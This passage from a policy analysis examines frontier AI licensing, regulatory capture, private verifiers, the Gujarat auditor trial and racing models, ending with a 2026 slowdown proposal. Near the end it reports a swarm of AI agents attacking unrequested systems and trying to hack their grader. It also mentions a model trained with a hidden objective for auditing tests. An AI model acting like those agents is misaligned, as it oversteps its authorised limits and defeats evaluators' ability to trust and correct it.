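Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 government-approved companies. Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. Commerce's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI scheduled the public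 launch for 9 July.

On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

### Was it a licence?

Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense, but only for foreign users. The Commerce Department could refuse it, and giving those users access without it would have been unlawful. Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, it in effect needed the export licence to sell the model to anyone.

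The White House official was legally right about GPT-5.6, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been very risky. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes a similar point about an earlier White House intervention over Mythos, which Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though it would have risked damaging an already poor relationship with the government.

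Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, predicted in early June that the executive order would amount to an involuntary licensing regime. On 26 June he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. That seems a fair description of June. Officials reached decisions fairly quickly after testing the models, but published nothing explaining how the next developer could pass.

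The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions in which the Commerce Department had not treated remote access to software as an export. The regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

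These events support the worry that officials with discretion may favour one large company over another better than they support the simplest version of the incumbency objection. The companies that suffered were incumbents, while startups could freely release models too weak to attract attention. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Ball told an interviewer that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at the company or reflected extreme caution about national security. Nobody has shown that it was retaliation, but without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell a punishment from an honest decision.

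Competitors could also exploit a regulator's discretion. Amazon had little reason to want Fable off the market because it is a major investor in Anthropic, but a rival could make a similar report and hope that officials would overreact. Existing airlines and hospitals used hearings on public need in much the same way.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the government was talking to "many more" companies and had no duty to broadcast a document just because it wasn't classified. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia.

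Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios the same day that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. A developer's own employees would have limited access to the model for up to 30 days, which could slow research at a company that uses its unreleased models for that work.

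Open models are excluded, so their developers avoid this delay. That should help some companies catch up with the leaders, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Small web vendors seem to have had the same problem under the GDPR.

Secrecy gives the companies briefed on the review a clearer advantage, because they can plan releases around it while other developers have to guess whether their next model will be covered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people at the briefed firms worried others would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Secrecy could therefore reduce safety as well as competition, since officials would see fewer models.

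The choice of trusted partners affects competition among security companies. A company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can find flaws in its customers' software sooner. Without criteria for joining the list, a small security company can't prepare to qualify. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned before the order was signed that this would let officials pick winners and losers. They still thought the order was worth having, because the cyber threat was serious and the alternative was government access through back channels with no stable rules.

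In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had not published the framework by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), and it appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

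### Limits on discretion

A licensing law could leave officials some judgement and still limit how they use it. Publishing the criteria would probably help newcomers most, as FDA guidance helped later entrants in Stern's study of medical devices. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing category of export controls to list the technical features of the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes published criteria for trusted partners. It also recommends that federally funded research centres assess the government's tests, because the NSA director currently both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and no outsider can catch mistakes.

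A deadline matters only if missing it has consequences. Until 1962, American drug law treated an application as approved if the FDA did not respond in time. Automatic approval would protect a startup that is running out of money, but it might let a dangerous model through because an office was short of staff. A law could limit automatic approval to models that score below a published danger level. The executive order does not back its 30-day limit with automatic approval, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

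Written reasons would have helped Anthropic, which could not easily fix a problem that Commerce had described only verbally. Officials could put classified evidence in a separate annex and publish the rest. Other developers could then treat the decision as a precedent, and Kaplow observed that precedents gradually turn a standard into something more like a rule. But the first applicants will mostly be the leading companies, so their practices may become the expected ones.

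The law could also require officials to grant a licence to anyone who meets the conditions, as they do with driving licences. They could not refuse a developer because the market already had enough developers, or because its chief executive had annoyed the president. But if one of the conditions is "adequate" mitigation, an official who wants to refuse can still call the mitigation inadequate. And if the conditions are precise but overlook some danger, officials would have to approve a model they believed to be unsafe. A duty to grant therefore works best alongside a separate emergency power.

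Courts can correct an official who ignores these limits, but often too late. Commerce withdrew its requirement a week after the customer sued, long before a court was likely to rule. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions, so a challenger has to make the harder argument that the department acted outside its powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing. A developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to avoid a lawsuit.

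The timing of court review matters too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision afterwards in federal court. Anthropic's leaked draft would have made officials persuade a court first. Requiring court approval first protects small developers better, because they might not survive long enough to win an appeal, but it could delay action by days that matter in a real emergency.

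The longer a suspension would keep a model off the market, the more evidence the government should need. Suppose that suspending a model for 45 days costs its developer and users $300 million, and that the attack officials fear would cause $10 billion of damage. If suspension would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 3%, so requiring officials to show that an attack is more likely than not would be much too strict. A year's suspension at the same rate would cost about $2.4 billion and be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 24%.

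This suggests that officials should be able to act quickly on limited evidence, but that the burden of proof should stay with them and get heavier over time. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order partly follows this pattern, because the government would need to make a new finding each time it renewed the order. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to persuade the government to lift the restrictions. It flew staff to Washington and built a new safety filter, and it could keep selling its other models in the meantime. A startup with a single product would have found this much harder.

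## Which design features limit capture, and what is the evidence for them?

Published criteria and court review limit what officials can do with a single application. Other designs address wider problems: small developers may be unable to afford compliance, large ones may have too much influence over officials, and a bad rule may last for decades. The evidence for most of these designs is thin or comes from other industries. The main exception is a randomised trial in India, which tested how to keep private pollution auditors honest, given that the plants they inspect normally choose and pay them.

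### Making compliance cheaper

Tiered duties protect small developers most directly, because a company below the lowest threshold pays nothing. But a threshold can discourage growth. French companies with 50 or more employees have many extra legal duties, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusually large number of firms stayed just below that size. An AI developer might similarly stop training just short of 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers reduce this problem by adding duties in stages.

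Fee waivers help much less because the fee is usually a small part of the total cost, as with new drugs and reactors. Free testing tools would reduce a larger part, the cost of testing. If a public agency developed the $20 million test from the earlier example and gave it away, a startup would pay only the $1 million it costs to run. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, in 2024. In June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). There is no good evidence yet on whether free tools bring in new AI developers. Stern found that published guidance shortened approval times for medical devices, which is encouraging but indirect evidence.

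Public computing addresses a natural barrier to entry more than a regulatory one. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers time on government and company computers. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI spent about 44 times that annual amount on research and development in 2025, and one training run of 10^26 operations would use roughly half of the annual budget. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on the legislature providing the money.

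These projects could help academics study models and small firms build specialised ones, but they are far too small to create a competitor to OpenAI. They could also make academics less dependent on company money, which most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw as a way for companies to gain influence. The American pilot reduces that dependence only partly, because companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft supply some of its computing.

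### Limiting influence over officials

A cooling-off period makes officials wait after leaving office before they can work for a company they regulated. This makes a future job less useful as a reward for leniency. Some officials do seem to favor future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

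It is less clear that cooling-off periods do more good than harm. In a 2011 study, Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that state utility commissioners covered by such rules were less likely to go into private-sector jobs than those who weren't, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. These drawbacks might be worse for an AI regulator, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for a few companies and may want to return to them. The FRONTIER Act has no cooling-off rule of its own. General federal ethics law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it doesn't stop them from taking jobs in the industry.

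Independent funding is meant to keep a regulator from needing the industry's goodwill. Tax money does this, but companies can lobby Congress to cut the regulator's budget. A compulsory fee is more secure, but much depends on what companies get in return. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees tied to review deadlines that the agency negotiates with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the analysis. A fee that came with no promises from the regulator would avoid this risk.

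The law could also make officials publish whom they met and what companies gave them. A competitor or a safety group could then answer claims it would otherwise not have heard. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency of this general kind. It would have been useful in August 2026, when a few companies were briefed on a review framework that others couldn't read. But there is little evidence that disclosure alone changes decisions, and it can't change them unless someone has the time to read the records and the standing to object.

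In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy, which they called tripartism. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group too. Because companies might also capture the group, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the role.

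The argument for tripartism is mostly theoretical. The closest evidence may come from the many American states where official consumer advocates argue against electricity companies' price increases. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states that had an advocate, although those states may have been tougher on utilities anyway. In AI, people would disagree about who speaks for the public. A group worried about engineered pandemics would push for stricter tests, while a group representing open-source developers would often push for looser ones. Giving both a seat seems reasonable, but giving either the power to block an application could recreate the competitor's veto in hospital licensing, especially if an incumbent funded the group.

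### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. A company that benefits from a bad rule then has to win a vote to keep the rule, rather than just prevent a vote on repealing it.

The evidence for sunset clauses is discouraging. Colorado passed a general sunset law in 1976 and most other states soon followed, partly to get rid of unnecessary licensing boards. In 2015 Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing a licence requirement for an occupation. Licensed workers turn up to defend their licence at each review, and hardly anyone turns up to oppose it, as Stigler would have predicted. A sunset clause closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, but Congress had already decided to deregulate airlines when it wrote the clause.

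An expiry date also gives companies that want weaker safety rules a chance to demand concessions in return for renewal. Since most AI lobbying so far has been for weaker rules, those concessions could do more harm than a rule that lasts too long. Scheduled review is a milder option. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it would require officials to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years, and to publish their reasons for raising a threshold or leaving it alone. Critics could then at least challenge those specific reasons.

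### Licensed private verifiers

Another approach is to give most of the inspection work to private companies and have the government regulate them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from a private regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulators would need a government licence, which they would keep only if they achieved outcomes the government set.

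For self-driving cars, the outcome could be an accident rate. A private regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often would lose its licence, so Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on price and efficiency instead of leniency. They also think a market would attract engineers and investors that a government agency can't, and that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 developers.

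This works less well for frontier AI, because disasters are too rare to calculate an accident rate. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that government-appointed experts should judge whether a private regulator's tests give "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make toxins. That is probably the best anyone could do at first, but the standard is discretionary and would favour verifiers who know the experts. Hadfield and Clark also admit that a competitive market for regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Perhaps half a dozen companies are big enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

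Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version before joining the Trump administration. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let a developer choose to have a licensed private body certify it and check it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification.

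To discourage lenient verifiers, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a verifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a verifier known to be careless.

This works only if developers believe the government would revoke the licence. Suppose a lenient verifier spares a developer a 30-day delay that would cost $82 million, the earlier estimate for a company spending $10 billion, and that losing its protection would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer would still gain on average by choosing the lenient verifier unless the chance of revocation was above about 8%. Officials might also hesitate to punish a verifier that had certified most of the industry. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left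 to audit most large American companies. When prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three.

The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the biggest developers and has stronger independence rules than its sponsors' brief descriptions suggest. Under the U.S. House text, verifiers would report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The head of each assessment would have to certify that the verifier had no conflicts. Officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, seriously departed from its approved plan or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on, among other things, whether there were enough verifiers to meet demand.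 These reports could give Congress early warning of capture, but the office could only recommend changes.

The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of it. Without this protection, perhaps nobody would insure a verifier. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which approved many of the bad investments behind the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning about intermediaries that face neither liability nor government oversight. Under the bill, the threat of losing their licence would be almost the only thing holding verifiers to account.

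Fathom praises the bill for making verifiers accountable for results. It also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses early, because the emergency order is available only when a catastrophe is imminent.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test of these arguments comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules were fairly strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

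In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial of an alternative. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

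1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of independent readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

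The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

A longer account of the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), explains why competition had failed. Plants paid an average of about $510 for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $850. Several reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit. Competition on price had driven out honest firms, which is close to the opposite of what Hadfield and Clark hope for.

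According to the same account, the researchers had worried that more truthful audits would force plants to close. By the end, they could survey 89% of the plants in the new system and 84% of the others, and nearly all the rest had closed. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that honest audits put small firms out of business.

In a separate part of the trial, raising government inspections from about two to four a year did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers argued in 2018 that the extra inspections, which they had assigned at random, found fewer serious violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. This is a point in favour of some official discretion.

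### Could AI developers shop for a lenient verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own verifier, the feature that the trial's researchers considered the core of the problem.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Presumably the developer |
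| Independent rechecks | Very few | 20% of visits, at random | Officials may order an extra assessment |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None specified |
| Loss of certification | Possible, on paper | Possible, on paper | Compulsory in several situations |

The bill bars developers from tying the annual auditor's pay to the result, but leaves the verifier's pay to regulations that officials have not yet written. It also doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same verifier. Gujarat's old system had such a limit and still failed.

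Shopping could be a bigger problem in AI than in Gujarat because AI verifiers would have so few customers. If three verifiers split six developers evenly, losing one client costs a verifier half its income. Evidence from finance also suggests that the risk of losing business matters. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

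On the other hand, an AI verifier would probably get more attention than an obscure pollution auditor, and the threat of losing its licence might be more credible. The trial also tested its four changes as a single package, so nobody knows how much random assignment contributed. If the government rechecked enough of the verifiers' work, it might not need to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers.

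Rechecking is harder in AI because two competent teams can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. An official could instead plant a known flaw in a test model and see whether the verifier finds it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did.

The trial suggests that any scheme for licensed verifiers should include a central fund and random rechecks, and should not let developers freely choose their verifier. Officials could assign a verifier with the right expertise and charge the developer a fixed levy. Verifiers would then have less reason to compete on price and perhaps to invent cheaper methods. Encouraging such methods was one of Hadfield and Clark's main reasons for wanting a market. That loss seems acceptable while there are so few developers and each mistake could be very harmful.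 Anthropic's leaked draft did the opposite by letting evaluators certify themselves.

In September 2026 California passed two laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits the legislation covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would add a separate Californian regime. It is too early to know whether registration will keep out small auditors.

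A single compulsory regulator would prevent companies from shopping among regulators. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in 2026, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). But an industry body could give the biggest companies influence over the rules for everyone else. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, and that critics still doubt it polices brokers adequately. Without similar supervision, an AI version would be the easiest of these designs to capture.

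### Disclosure and liability instead of a licence

Disclosure rules would be much easier on small developers than a licence. The highest estimate of first-year costs under New York's RAISE Act was about $1.1 million, and developers don't have to wait for official approval. Disclosure could also help newcomers, who could learn from the leaders' published safety methods instead of having to work them out themselves. But a developer can disclose a danger and release the model anyway.

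Liability costs nothing up front, but it can deter small firms far too little, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A developer with $100 billion would pay an average of $10 million a year. One with $50 million would pay an average of only $50,000, because it would go bankrupt before covering the rest. So liability gives the small developer much less reason to take care, even though its model is just as dangerous.

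Liability favours large companies in other ways. Business customers may want a supplier that can cover their legal costs, and a promise to do so is worth more from Microsoft than from a startup. The standard of care would also be uncertain until courts had decided some cases, and a large company can better afford the lawsuits that would settle it. Ball argues that open-weight developers would be worst off, because a court could always find that a closed model would have had stronger safeguards. Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money, so if a startup misused an Anthropic model in its product, they would probably sue Anthropic.

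Ball's scheme would change this balance. Once the leading developers were certified, a startup that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits from which they were protected, so a voluntary certificate might become almost as necessary as a licence. The protection might also make developers less careful, as Rogers thinks happened with medical devices.

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance so that people harmed by AI can be compensated even if the developer goes bankrupt. But insurers have little data on AI disasters and might charge a new developer far more than an established one, or refuse to cover it. A refusal would keep the new developer out of the market much as being denied a licence would.

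## If licensing leaves fewer developers, is that a cost or a benefit?

The market loses a competitor when a developer gives up, whether because of a licence, an insurer or a nervous investor. Critics of licensing see this as a loss, while some people who worry about AI disasters see it as a gain, because developers racing against many rivals have more reason to cut corners. Others think that leaving powerful AI to two or three companies is itself dangerous. These views clashed in autumn 2026, when leading developers proposed to slow down together and the Trump administration accused them of trying to shut out competitors.

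### Why fewer racers might be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

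A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

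s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes less care.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is limited by the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which the runner-up could beat only by abandoning all precautions. The probability of disaster is then 70%.

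The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to five teams and then to two, with enmity set to 1. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, so recklessness counts for more than skill when µ is low.

| What each team knows | µ = 0.5 | µ = 2 | µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 90% → 75% | 60% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own | 92% → 83% | 67% → 33% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
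| Everyone's | 92% → 83% | 67% → 42% | 22% → 10% |

Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk of disaster, but not by much when recklessness gives the greatest advantage. It slightly increases the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team is more likely to win against one rival than against four.

Information about rivals' progress mostly makes things worse, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Real AI developers sell their models and publish test scores, so their situation is probably closest to the one in the bottom row.

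The model supports licensing less than it might seem to, because it compares races with different numbers of randomly drawn teams, while a costly licence would tend to remove the weakest. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up. If the three weakest of five teams drop out, that lead stays the same, and at µ = 2 the risk stays at 67% instead of falling to 42%. A weak team might catch up later, which a model of a single race can't capture. Still, the model offers little reason to welcome a rule that shuts out startups while the two leaders carry on.

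A licence could also set a minimum safety level, which the model leaves out. If the regulator could hold every team to at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, whether there were two teams or five. Most of the benefit would then come from the licence conditions rather than from having fewer competitors, although a regulator might find two developers easier to inspect than five. The minimum would not apply to teams outside the regulator's reach, such as Chinese developers if the licence were American.

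### Why a few developers might be more dangerous

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, argued in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could concentrate power. He pointed out that a company with a full AI model can do much more with it than customers can with the restricted product it sells them. Under licensing, only the licensed companies, and perhaps governments, would have the full models. If AI turns out to be as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, those few organisations could dominate everyone else and keep themselves in charge. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and spread access widely, so that the rest of society could defend itself.

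Howard's argument is clever because it gets stronger the more powerful its opponents think AI will be. It is most convincing about political and economic power, where wide access gives people some means of resisting. It is much less convincing about biological weapons, since one attacker may be enough to start a pandemic, and giving everyone else the same model won't necessarily stop it. The cost of computing has also limited the frontier to about five developers already, so much of the concentration Howard feared would exist without licensing.

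A second danger, which Kapoor and Narayanan also raised in 2023, is that everyone depends on the same few models. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose each AI developer independently has a 5% chance each year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw, and customers are spread evenly among developers. On average, 5% of customers are affected each year, however many developers there are. But the chance that at least half are affected in the same year is nearly 10% with two developers and only about 0.1% with five.

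That calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the flaws are unrelated. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train on similar data and copy each other's methods, so five of them offer less variety than they would if they worked independently.

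Fewer developers would also mean less scrutiny. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. Regulators can also compare developers, so if one claims that a safety test is impossible, they can ask why a competitor manages to run it. Employees who object to their company's actions can leave for a competitor if one exists.

### Two licensed developers still racing

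On the racing argument, a licence that leaves two nearly level American developers is not much of an improvement. In the earlier example, which involved only two teams, the leader's 0.3 advantage still led to a 70% risk. Reducing enmity would help more. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would lose less by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared technology, common aims and mergers as ways to make rivals less hostile. A merger of the last two developers would end the race between them but create the monopoly that worries Howard.

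The concentration argument is also weak here if it is used only to justify adding competitors. A third developer would make customers less dependent on the other two, but it would also be one more team that might gamble. Having only two developers does, however, make enforcement harder. Suspending one company's licence would give the other a temporary monopoly, so the regulator might tolerate failings that it would punish in a market of ten.

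Two developers could therefore be under pressure to race while also holding near-monopoly power. But two would find it easier than ten to agree on a slower pace and to check that each was keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race. However, agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny in any industry.

### The proposal to slow down together

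*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and might outrun people's ability to control it. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

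Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
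2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right."

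The second step was legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies agreed to raise prices. Amodei therefore wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. According to Constantin, he said governments would only have to permit the discussions, not join them. The European Union has no equivalent waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

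Earlier in the year, senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no such exemption had become law when Amodei wrote.

The companies' case fits the racing model well. A developer that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one, so even a developer that sincerely wants to slow down has reason to wait for an agreement. But the same agreement could save the companies money. OpenAI, for example, could cut its research budget if it knew its rivals were cutting theirs. The fact that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives.

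### "Moat-digging"

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies requesting regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

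Ferguson was right that a slowdown agreement and entry rules matter more in combination than separately. If five leading developers slowed down and anyone could enter the market, a sixth would soon overtake them, and the agreement would collapse. A cartel would therefore want entry rules. But a sincere safety agreement would also need to bind newcomers, because a reckless sixth developer would defeat its purpose. The cartel and the safety agreement would look much the same from outside, at least until the companies had to choose between a rule that covered newcomers and one that kept them out.

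The administration soon called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown, which went beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described in public. An exemption for safety discussions would do little to protect incumbents, but one that covered the slowdown itself would let them limit competition legally. Other officials were more cautious. A senior American enforcer said the authorities needed to hear more before deciding whether safety collaborations were a problem, and the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

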